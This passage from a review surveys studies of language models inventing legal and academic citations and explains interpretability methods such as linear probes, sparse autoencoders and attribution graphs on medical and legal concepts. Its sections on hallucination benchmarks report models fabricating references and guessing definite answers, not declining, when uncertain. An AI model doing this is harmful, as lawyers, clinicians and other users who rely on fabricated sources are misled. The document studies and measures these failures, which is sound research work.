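The looser figures are probably closer to the share of cited papers that don't exist. They still vary more than twofold between models, and a newer model isn't always better. On the strict measure, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. Naser did not test the largest models or those specialised for reasoning.

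Models also hallucinated more when asked for recent work (74.1% on the strict measure) than for foundational work (55.0%). Both figures are above the overall rate, presumably because that rate also includes a task in which models chose papers from a list. The instructions may also have encouraged guessing. They told models to cite only papers they were confident existed but also to list at least eight, so a model that was confident about only five could not follow both instructions.

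#### Do models invent references when nobody asks for any?

Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics without references, and found no formal citations in the 3,030 responses. He concludes that asking for citations induces the fabrication, which isn't an intrinsic tendency of the models.

The result can't support that conclusion, because the control prompts told the models not to cite papers or authors. It shows that the models followed the instruction. A better control would ask for an explanation without mentioning references. Even if that control gave the same result, it would offer lawyers little reassurance, because a legal brief needs citations even when the request doesn't mention them.

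#### Agreement between models

Real references tend to recur, both across models and when the same model is asked again. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real paper at the strict threshold, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. Naser suggests that models which learned about a real paper can all retrieve it, while each makes up different fake ones. When a request was made to the same model three times, references that appeared only once matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, and those that appeared at least twice matched 88.9% of the time.

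A user would gain less from requiring agreement between models than the rise from 16.5% to 95.6% suggests. The 16.5% covers only references that no other model gave. A user who trusted one model's whole list would do better, since 58% of all citations in the audit passed the strict test. Requiring agreement also favours famous work. The typical verified reference was to a paper with hundreds of citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. A lawyer who kept only the cases that three models agreed on would probably lose the obscure decision closest to the client's facts. Agreement shows that a source exists, but the source may still not support the claim.

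Fake references also look slightly different from real ones. They list fewer authors, and only 5% include "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. A classifier that used only such surface details distinguished verified from unverified references with an AUC of 0.88. The AUC averaged 0.83 on references from models that were not in its training data.

### Tools that search before they answer

Legal publishers sell research tools that search a database and then give the results to a language model, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. This should prevent most invented cases, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim with 202 legal questions. They found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often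 than GPT-4 without a database.

These percentages aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' 1% to 7%. Magesh and colleagues counted a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, even if every case was real. One tool, for example, relied on a real case for its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. When asked about the opinions of a judge who never existed, the tool responded with a real case by someone else. Questions with a false premise like this made up 11% of the test, and another 35% concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law. Because the questions were so demanding, the results don't show how often the tools fail in ordinary use.

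They are also old, since the researchers finished their first tests in April 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* reports that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Westlaw its CoCounsel in August 2025. Ma (2025), in *Fact or Fiction?*, found that Westlaw's earlier tool had improved but still hallucinated repeatedly. In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. The case shows that a current tool can still contribute to a faulty brief, but not how often this happens.

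Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten general chatbots with web search. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. In a second test, which used expert questions, medicine was among the fields with the highest rates of failed links. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though some of these were real pages that had since disappeared.

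Rao and colleagues reduced the share of failed links to below 1% in each of three models by giving them a small program that tests links and letting them correct their answers. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the same program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

Checking a legal citation takes more than testing a link. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them by searching legal databases. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall F1 score of 55% implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong, so a lawyer using it would spend much of the time clearing good citations. It caught only 52.8% of the incorrect page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

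### Guessing instead of declining to answer

Models tested in *LegalCiteBench* rarely declined to answer when they couldn't produce the right citation. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers on the recall and case-matching tasks still named a specific case or citation. *LegalCiteBench* also tested three small open models with an instruction not to guess if they were uncertain. Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, went from never declining to declining 37% of the time, and Qwen3, with 14 billion, went from 10% to 30%. Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model declined only 2% of the time. The instruction prevented some wrong answers, but none of the three models became better at giving correct citations.

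Models also differ in how readily they offer references. In the academic audit, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano each gave fewer than 3,600 references, while the other eight models each gave more than 6,800. Those two also had the lowest hallucination rates on the strict measure. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when they are confident. Giving fewer references doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since GPT-5-nano ranked only fifth of the ten on the looser measure.

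## Reading medical and legal concepts from a model's activations

Counting invented citations shows how often a model fails, but not what information about the case it had encoded. When a model gives a client bad advice about a trade secret, its activations may not have encoded the fact that the company never protected the secret, or they may have encoded it even though the advice didn't reflect it. To find out which happened, researchers usually start by training a linear probe on the activations.

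### How to build a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations encode factor F19 from the trade-secret catalogue, which says that the plaintiff took no security measures. They label short case descriptions by whether F19 is present, run each description through the model, and save the residual stream at one layer. The stream has one vector per token, so they average the vectors, or keep only the last, to get a single vector $x$ for each description.

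They then fit a *logistic classifier*, which turns $x$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{F19} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. If $x$ had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the classifier had learned weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the sum would be $3-0.5-1=1.5$ and the probability about 0.82. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

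$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability for description $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if F19 is present and 0 if it isn't. The sum punishes confident mistakes. The last term discourages large weights, which tend to fit quirks of the training texts. The language model itself doesn't change.

The last step is to test the probe on descriptions left out of its training data. A probe often has thousands of weights, and when it has more weights than training texts, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

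### Checks on a high score

A probe can do well on new texts and still reveal little about the model. If every F19 case contains the phrase "no access controls", that phrase alone is enough to identify them. Researchers check for this with a *words-only baseline*, a classifier that uses the words and word pairs in a text but not the model's activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the test texts are too easy to show that the model has done more than record the words.

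Another check is a *control task*, which uses arbitrary but consistent labels. Researchers might toss a coin for each industry, so that, for example, all aerospace cases are labeled positive and all biotech cases negative. If a probe learns this meaningless rule as easily as it learns F19, its success on F19 may come from the probe's flexibility. Tossing a coin for each case instead would be a weaker check, because no probe could predict the labels of new cases.

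Related texts also have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Two of the published F19 examples in the legal study below concern different companies but share the sentence "The company kept the specifications on a shared drive with no access controls." If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe could classify the test example correctly just by detecting that sentence. The same problem arises in medicine when a patient has several notes.

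### Twenty-six legal factors in three small models

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained probes for all 26 trade-secret factors. A language model wrote 6,992 passages of two to four sentences that each expressed a factor, and 901 that expressed none. A second model labelled every passage, and a third settled disagreements. In a blind check of 220 passages, human judgments matched the labels on 217.

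The probes read activations at three layers in each of three open models, Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. At the best layer, the probes for every factor in every model had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 on held-out passages, so information about the factors can be decoded from these models.

But the words-only baseline was nearly perfect too. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their result therefore doesn't separate the legal factor from the wording that expresses it. They kept passages that the model had written together on the same side of the split, which prevents one easy way of scoring high without detecting the factor. They didn't report a control task.

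#### How much one feature can tell

The researchers also tested whether a few sparse-autoencoder features could replace the probe. For each factor, they searched as many as 65,536 features at a layer for the one that best separated positive from negative cases in the training passages. The table gives the mean AUC on the test passages at each model's middle layer.

| Features available to the classifier | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
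|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

The selected features are clearly informative, but random features are a weak baseline, especially since many are inactive. A harder test would compare each feature with the single most informative word for its factor, which might do as well for some factors.

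Even with an AUC of 0.95, a lawyer who searched a set like this for one factor would have to read many false alarms. The test set has about 135 positive passages per factor and up to 3,800 negative ones. On average, a positive passage would rank below 5% of the negatives, or up to about 190 passages. Zhang and Ashley recommend adding measures that use a fixed threshold.

A single feature identified deception (F26) almost perfectly in all three models. The lowest single-feature AUCs, from 0.861 to 0.911, were for F14, that the defendant used materials under confidentiality restrictions. This may be because F14 combines two facts, the restriction and the use. Using five features raised its AUC to about 0.97.

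#### One feature for two legal questions

In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single indicator of both F16, that someone *could* reverse-engineer the product, and F25, that the defendant *did*. That difference can decide whether a precedent binds. Zhang and Ashley suggest that the feature responds to both questions about reverse engineering.

The feature's AUC for F25 was 0.951, which can't settle whether it distinguishes the two. In the F25 test, passages that express only F16 make up about 3.5% of the negatives. A feature that separated F25 perfectly from everything else, but only guessed between F25 and F16, would still score

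$$0.965 + 0.035 \times 0.5 \approx 0.98$$

The probe on the full activations had an AUC of at least 0.998 for F25. By the same arithmetic, it must have ranked F25 passages above F16 passages more than nine times in ten. So the smallest model's activations do differ between "could" and "did", even though its best single feature may not. The probe may still have relied on verbs such as "dismantled", which are more likely to appear in a story about a completed act.

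In the two larger models, different features were the best indicators of F16 and F25. But in both models, the same feature was the best indicator of F24 (the information was available from public sources) and F27 (the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum).

### Contrast pairs for legal factors

Zhang and Ashley propose testing passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. The invented examples below show how such a test could work.

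| What changes | First passage | Second passage | What the probe should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who protected the secret | Arden sued Brill over a formula. Arden kept it in a locked safe, and Brill left it on an open drive. | Arden sued Brill over a formula. Brill kept it in a locked safe, and Arden left it on an open drive. | Score the first higher for security measures (F6) |
| Whether it happened | Brill could have taken the valve apart to learn its design, but hired Arden's engineer. | Brill took the valve apart to learn its design, then hired Arden's engineer. | Score the second higher for F25, and both high for F16 |
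| What the lock protected | Arden locked the laboratory that held the formula. | Arden locked the canteen beside the laboratory that held the formula. | Score the first higher for F6 |
| Only the wording | Brill reverse-engineered the valve. | Brill bought a valve, sawed it in half and measured every part. | Score both high for F25 |

The first pair becomes more useful if researchers also write two versions in which Brill sues Arden. A words-only classifier gives each word and word pair a score and adds them up. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the totals for the words that show who sued, and $k_A$ and $k_B$ the totals for the words that show who used the safe. The plaintiff protected the secret in the versions that score $s_A+k_A$ and $s_B+k_B$, and failed to in those that score $s_A+k_B$ and $s_B+k_A$. But

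$$(s_A+k_A)+(s_B+k_B)=(s_A+k_B)+(s_B+k_A)$$

so the classifier can't score both of the first two above both of the others. To get all four right, it would need to know that the company that sued is the one that used the safe. If a probe trained on ordinary passages succeeded on many such sets, with new names each time, the model must have connected the two facts before the probe read its activations.

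Researchers should then report the share of pairs that the probe orders correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A probe that had learned only the vocabulary of locks and safes might score 0.99 on the original passages but 50% on the pairs in the first row. A probe that passed would show that the model represents the factor, though the model might still not use it in its rulings.

### Where medical knowledge sits in a model

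Medical researchers have looked for a wider range of concepts, usually with less exact definitions. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) maps the layers where five open models handle ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. The models had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and the smallest was more than three times the size of the largest model in the legal study.

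The researchers combined four methods to make the maps. They compressed the activations into fewer dimensions to check whether related prompts ended up close together, and measured how sensitive the answer was to small changes in a layer's weights. They also removed layers one at a time and had GPT-4o rate the damage to the response. Finally, they swapped activations between prompts (activation patching).

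For Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters, 80 layers), the map places age in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and drugs in layers 15 to 45. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama stores most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. In Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, however, most of the analyses pointed to the second half. These results give no general rule for where to place a medical probe.

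The four methods also used different prompts. For age, the compression method used sentences such as "He is 20 years old." The sensitivity test used a question about the age at which a person legally becomes an adult, and the layer-removal test used one about how long people live around the world. The patching test compared a 75-year-old whose memory problems were probably due to dementia with a 5-year-old for whom the expected answer was epilepsy. When these methods identify the same layer, that layer may help with several tasks rather than store the concept of age. Removing an early layer can also damage a model's answers on any topic, so the maps would be more convincing if they were compared with results from the same tests on non-medical prompts.

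#### Weak clusters and strange shapes

Marinescu and colleagues measured how well the activations for related prompts cluster with a *silhouette score*. For one prompt, this is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to prompts in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score below 0 means that prompts tend to be closer to another group than to their own. If the distances were 8 and 10, the score would be 0.2.

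The best scores across the five models were similarly low, at 0.24 for symptoms and 0.21 for diseases. Gemma 3 scored below zero on both at every layer. Its medically trained version, MedGemma, did not do meaningfully better.

The researchers also report that Llama groups drugs more by medical specialty than by how the drugs work. Its best scores were 0.19 (uncertainty 0.13) for specialty and 0.07 (uncertainty 0.08) for mechanism, so the difference may be noise. If the difference is real, Llama may encode who prescribes a drug better than what the drug does in the body.

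Activations can contain information about a concept even when prompts cluster weakly by that concept. A linear probe can use a direction that contributes little to the overall distance between prompts, so it can easily decode a concept that isn't visible on a map.

In one of Llama's middle layers, the map of activations for different ages has a jump between 17 and 18 that is hard to interpret. Marinescu and colleagues think the model separates teenagers from adults, and warn that it might treat the younger group differently. But the prompts gave only a person's age and no medical details, so the jump could reflect how often people write about 18 as the age of adulthood. Researchers could test whether the jump affects care by asking the model for the dose of the same drug for patients aged 17 and 18, and checking whether the dose jumps too.

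On the compressed map of the model's activations, the sequence of disease stages curved back on itself. In Parkinson's disease, for example, some late stages were closer to the healthy state than earlier stages were. The study covers only four diseases and doesn't test whether the model confuses severe illness with health, which would be alarming. The compression method preserves close neighbours better than long distances, so it may be partly responsible for the loop.

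### Cancer staging and strong features

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) examined models' activations after finding that the models' answers were unstable. They tested GPT-5 and two open medical models, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and the 70-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM, on 355 altered versions of cancer cases that doctors had validated. The models had to stage each cancer, which means working out how far it has grown and spread. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted accuracy by more than 50%. The models also gave definite stages for cases that lacked the information needed to determine a stage.

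The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens from 50,000 hospital notes in MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from a Boston hospital. In MedGemma, the most active features identified each word, and weaker ones carried its meaning in context. For instance, "mass" might strongly activate a feature for that word, and much more weakly activate one indicating that the mass was a tumour. OpenBioLLM spread this information more evenly.

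This is a reason to be careful with the common practice of reading only a model's most active features. In MedGemma, those features could list the note's vocabulary but leave out the difference between "spread to the liver" and "no spread to the liver".

Modi and colleagues also found that the effect of giving the models retrieved information depended on the encoding, and suggest that a fix for one architecture may harm another. But they compared only two models, which also differ in size and training, so it's hard to attribute the effect to the encoding. The encoding also doesn't explain why a new prompt format changes the stage. To explain that, researchers would have to change the weak contextual features and see whether the stage changes too.

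### Concepts in models of health records

Some medical models are trained to predict the next event in a patient's record, which is written as a list of codes instead of sentences. A record might list a high troponin result (a sign of heart damage), then a drug, then a transfer to intensive care. These models aren't chatbots, but studying them avoids one difficulty of the legal study because the codes have no synonyms.

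*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model trained on MIMIC-IV. Some individual features seemed to match known syndromes, which are sets of findings that tend to occur together. The researchers had a language model interpret the features, then checked whether they were active in patients with the matching held-out diagnosis codes. This check provides better evidence than a plausible name alone. They also used activation patching to test how lower-level features combine into syndromes, and found measurable effects in later layers.

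A feature's name can leave out some of what the feature responds to. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* describes a feature in Gemma 2 models that seemed to identify Black patients. It responded to "African American" but also to words that link race with stigma, so a hospital that relied on the feature's name would miss an association it needed to know about.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, show how concepts build up through the layers of a much smaller model, with 14.5 million parameters. At the first layer, 45.7% of features responded to a single code. By layer 6, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 codes. One of these features combined benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the drugs that sedate patients on ventilators. Another responded to high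 troponin together with a raised white blood cell count and was the best single predictor of death.

They then compared three ways to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. One probe used sparse features, another used the full activations, and a baseline only counted the codes in each patient's record. The eICU patients come from a separate database that the underlying model hadn't trained on.

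| Records used | Sparse features | Full activations | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |

With records from the whole stay, the sparse features look almost perfect at predicting death. But the end of a dying patient's record can include an order for comfort care only, so the probe may be detecting a decision that doctors made because they expected the death. With only the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV records, the sparse features did worse than counting codes. The full activations did better than counting codes in both databases, which suggests that they contain information about the patients that the codes alone don't show, and that the autoencoder lost some of it.

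When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of features recurred, so they treat individual features as illustrations. The sedation feature may describe a real pattern in the patients' treatment, but another team that retrained the autoencoder couldn't expect to find it.

### Note formatting in place of clinical signs

A model that reads hospital notes can also learn from their layout. If doctors use a longer template for very sick patients, a line of dashes from that template would predict death even though it contains no medical information. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) looked for such features and tried to stop models from using them.

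The study used 49,832 discharge notes of intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, and kept each patient's notes together when splitting the data. The task was to predict which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital, and about 1,830 did. The models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, are small classifiers rather than chat models.

A sparse autoencoder first split one layer's activations into 8,192 features. For each feature, a language model read the ten passages that activated it most and judged whether it reflected formatting or something clinical. It did this three times. Mu and Chen suppressed a feature only if all three judgments called it an artifact, either of formatting or of the removal of patients' names, and unrelated to mortality. To suppress the set $A$ of such features, they subtracted what each one contributed to the activation vector $h$:

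$$\tilde h = h-\sum_{j\in A} z_j d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is how active feature $j$ is and $d_j$ is its direction. Everything else in $h$ stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The researchers then trained the later layers on the altered activations. As a simpler alternative, they deleted the visible artifacts from the notes before training. The table shows the resulting AUCs with one type of autoencoder.

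| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artifacts deleted from the notes | Artifact features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

Suppression helped in three of these settings, though deleting the text helped nearly as much in one of them. At both layers, suppression with a second type of autoencoder helped ClinicalBERT but slightly hurt Clinical-Longformer. The benefit seems real for ClinicalBERT but doubtful for Clinical-Longformer.

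In another test, removing artifact features from ClinicalBERT improved its predictions, while removing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. So the improvement didn't come simply from giving the model less information. The test goes further than a probe because it changes the activations, but the later layers were retrained after each change. The results therefore show which information is useful during training, and only indirectly what the original model relied on.

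Mu and Chen also estimated how much each remaining feature affected the predictions. Features for palliative care and severe lung disease raised the predicted risk of death, and features for walking independently lowered it. These effects make clinical sense, but "palliative care" in a note often records that doctors already expect the patient to die. A model that uses it is relying on their judgment, much like the model given comfort-care orders. One of the strongest features lowering the risk responded to mentions of discharge, although every patient in the data had been discharged. This feature seems to reflect how notes are written more than how healthy patients are, and the strict rule of three matching judgments may have failed to exclude it.

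All the notes came from one institution, so the experiment couldn't test the situation that motivated it, in which a hospital with different templates uses the model and the dashes it learned from mean something else.

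## Tracing the steps of a diagnosis inside a model

Probes and individual features show what a model's activations contain at one layer. In a diagnosis, a clinician first infers a possible disease from the findings, then uses it to decide what to ask next. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to recover that sequence inside a model for a single prompt.

### How to build an attribution graph

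Researchers first train transcoders to stand in for the model's MLPs. A transcoder turns an MLP's input $x$ into a list of feature activities $a(x)$, most of them zero, and uses that list to predict the MLP's output. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a(x)\rVert_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* version, whose features can write to several layers. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

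Next, the researchers run the model on one prompt and record which features are active. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect (its error for Haiku was about 22%), so they add the missing part back as "error nodes". These make the stand-in's output match the model's exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and hold them fixed. A feature's input is then the sum of its contributions, each equal to the source's activity times the strength of its connection. Suppose a "pregnancy" feature has an activity of 5 and a connection of 0.6 to a disease feature, so it contributes 3. If "high blood pressure" contributes 2 and "headache" 0.5, the total is 5.5. If the disease feature needs more than 4 to switch on, the graph predicts that it would stay off without the pregnancy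 feature, because the total would be only 2.5.

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines. People therefore group features that play a similar role, such as several that respond to "Texas", and label each group. Labelling is error-prone even in arithmetic, where concepts are more clearly defined than in medicine. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, which would save labour, but someone would still have to check the labels.

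The last step is to intervene in the original model, usually by pushing a group of features below zero to see whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first one off. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention and much worse many layers later. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. A successful intervention therefore supports the overall structure of a graph more than its details.

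Because attention is held fixed, a graph can miss how a model chooses among the options in a medical exam question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention carried out that step. A graph for a MedQA question could have the same gap, so an open-ended prompt is a better choice for tracing a diagnosis.

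### A pregnant patient with high blood pressure

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt of this kind in March 2025. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are mildly elevated. The model has to name the symptom the doctors should ask about if they can ask about only one other.

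Haiku's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features that respond to the word, to the condition's symptoms and to discussions of the condition were all active.

In the graph, features for the patient's condition and symptoms feed into the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. This is medically sensible, since a patient who isn't pregnant and hasn't recently given birth can't have preeclampsia. The preeclampsia features then activate features for further signs of the disease, including the two that the model named. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts are also active. These disorders are a rival explanation because they too can cause pain in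 the upper right abdomen.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. The features for the disease's other symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

A probe for preeclampsia couldn't have shown which findings pointed to the disease or whether the answer depended on it. Suppressing the preeclampsia features didn't merely spoil the answer but changed it to a sensible question about the other candidate diagnosis, which is good evidence that the model used preeclampsia as an intermediate concept. The evidence that it used the other diagnosis is weaker, because the new question was about loss of appetite, which also goes naturally with the nausea mentioned in the prompt. Suppressing the gallbladder features as well would show whether they produced the new answer.

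Lindsey and colleagues call this a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms, and warn that it doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. It also comes from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their method worked, and even for those prompts the graphs cover a small fraction of what the model was doing. The preeclampsia case therefore shows that Haiku can use a suspected disease to choose a follow-up question, but not how often it does so.

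#### Three less tidy cases

The same researchers published graphs for three similar prompts but reported no interventions on them. In one prompt, a patient had a fever, confusion, a stiff neck and a severe headache, and Haiku suggested asking about a rash. In the graph, features for the stiff neck activated features for meningitis, an infection around the brain, which made "rash" a more likely answer. This pathway looks much like the one in the preeclampsia case.

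Another patient developed a severe headache at the gym, and Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness. The graph contains features for bleeding around the brain, the dangerous possibility here, but also features for symptoms of meningitis, which wasn't especially likely. A stiff neck is a sign of both, so the meningitis features may have been part of why Haiku suggested the right question.

The third patient was a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, saying the answer would significantly change the diagnostic approach. In the graph, the breathlessness and swollen ankles led to heart failure, as they should. Features for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart also pushed the model towards "chest pain", but they received only weak input from any of his symptoms. Asking about chest pain is useful because it helps to distinguish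 the two conditions. A doctor who read only Haiku's explanation would have had no reason to doubt it, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two conditions or was influenced by how quickly a blocked artery can kill.

### Direct and multi-step paths in a small model

Tan, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), drew similar graphs for Gemma 2 2B, an open model with two billion parameters. They compared the original model with a version they had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on about 24,000 medical examples. They changed only the MLPs, leaving attention unchanged. Existing transcoders almost never reproduced the fine-tuned model's most likely next token, so the team adapted them to the new model, which took far less computation than training new ones.

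The researchers distinguished paths in their graphs that led directly from symptoms to a disease, which they call pattern matching, from paths that passed through intermediate medical concepts. Both kinds appeared together, much as Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin appeared beside the route through Texas. When the original model correctly diagnosed diabetes, it relied mainly on direct paths.

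The most interesting case is a patient with HIV. In the original model, direct paths led from fever, weight loss and thrush (a yeast infection) to the correct disease. A longer path led from fever to flu, then to pneumococcal infection, and then to tuberculosis. The last step is wrong, because pneumococcus and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis are different organisms. The longer path had more weight, and the model gave the wrong diagnosis.

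So the model would have done better here by relying on pattern matching. Multi-step reasoning helps only if the steps are sound, and a researcher who treated intermediate concepts as a sign of quality would have preferred the path that led to the misdiagnosis. The graph does show the weak step, which suggests teaching the model what causes tuberculosis.

#### The effect of fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, the model diagnosed HIV correctly. Its graph now had a path from viruses and other pathogens to opportunistic infections (ones that take hold when immunity is weak), then to immune deficiency, and finally to HIV. Tan and colleagues describe this as a move from superficial pattern matching toward "genuine causal understanding".

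The new path follows real medical relationships. HIV weakens the immune system, which allows other infections, and the path runs from those infections back to their cause. But the researchers don't report intervening on the path to test whether it affects the answer. If they suppressed the "immune deficiency" features and the model still answered HIV, the path might have contributed little to the answer. Fine-tuning on thousands of descriptions of symptoms and diseases could also have strengthened the direct path from thrush and weight loss to HIV, which would have improved the diagnosis without any new understanding.

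There is little evidence beyond this one patient. Tan and colleagues report that fine-tuning increased the activity of features labeled "correct reasoning" and reduced that of features labeled "wrong reasoning." People assigned these labels by hand, using graphs for ten selected examples. Labelers who know the right diagnosis can easily read sound reasoning into a path that leads to it. Ten examples are also too few to show how often either kind of path decides an answer.

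On a benchmark of uncommon patient cases, accuracy rose from 50.79% to 52.27%. On 1,000 questions, that would be about 15 more correct answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger general model without this training, scored 65.55%. The answers' similarity to the reference answers rose more, from 51.21 to 56.36. But similarity also rose when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, including attention, even though accuracy fell by 0.73 points, so closer wording is poor evidence of better diagnosis.

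If fine-tuning had replaced matching with understanding, it should have had a larger effect than this, at least on cases where the original model took a wrong step. The result supports the more modest conclusion that fine-tuning can change which path has the most weight in a particular case. Tan and colleagues list their reliance on case studies as a limitation, and say they haven't extensively tested whether the same mechanisms appear in larger models.

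#### How the tool affects the number of steps

How direct a path looks also depends on the type of transcoder. Tan and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, while Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer ones. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the average path from prompt to answer had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. Some of the extra steps only repeated a concept. On a prompt about capitals, one per-layer path passed through seven features in a row that all represented Copenhagen. Such a path isn't multi-step reasoning, because its steps add no new concept.

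Cross-layer transcoders can produce the opposite error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a toy model whose real steps are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the same outputs but hid how the model had computed them. The penalty on active features favoured this replacement. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

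This flaw hides intermediate steps, so it weakens claims that a model reached an answer without any. If a cross-layer graph showed a direct line from "chest pain" to "heart attack", the model might still have used an intermediate concept that the transcoder left out. The flaw gives no reason to doubt the preeclampsia result, because researchers found an intermediate step there and confirmed it by intervening.

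### Reworded questions that flip the answer

A model that reasons soundly from an X-ray should give the same answer however a doctor words the question. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested nine models that read both images and text on 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings of those questions. A model might answer "no" when asked if an X-ray shows a pneumothorax but "yes" when asked if it shows a collapsed lung, which is another name for the same condition. Between 3% and 37% of answers flipped, depending on the model and the set of X-rays.

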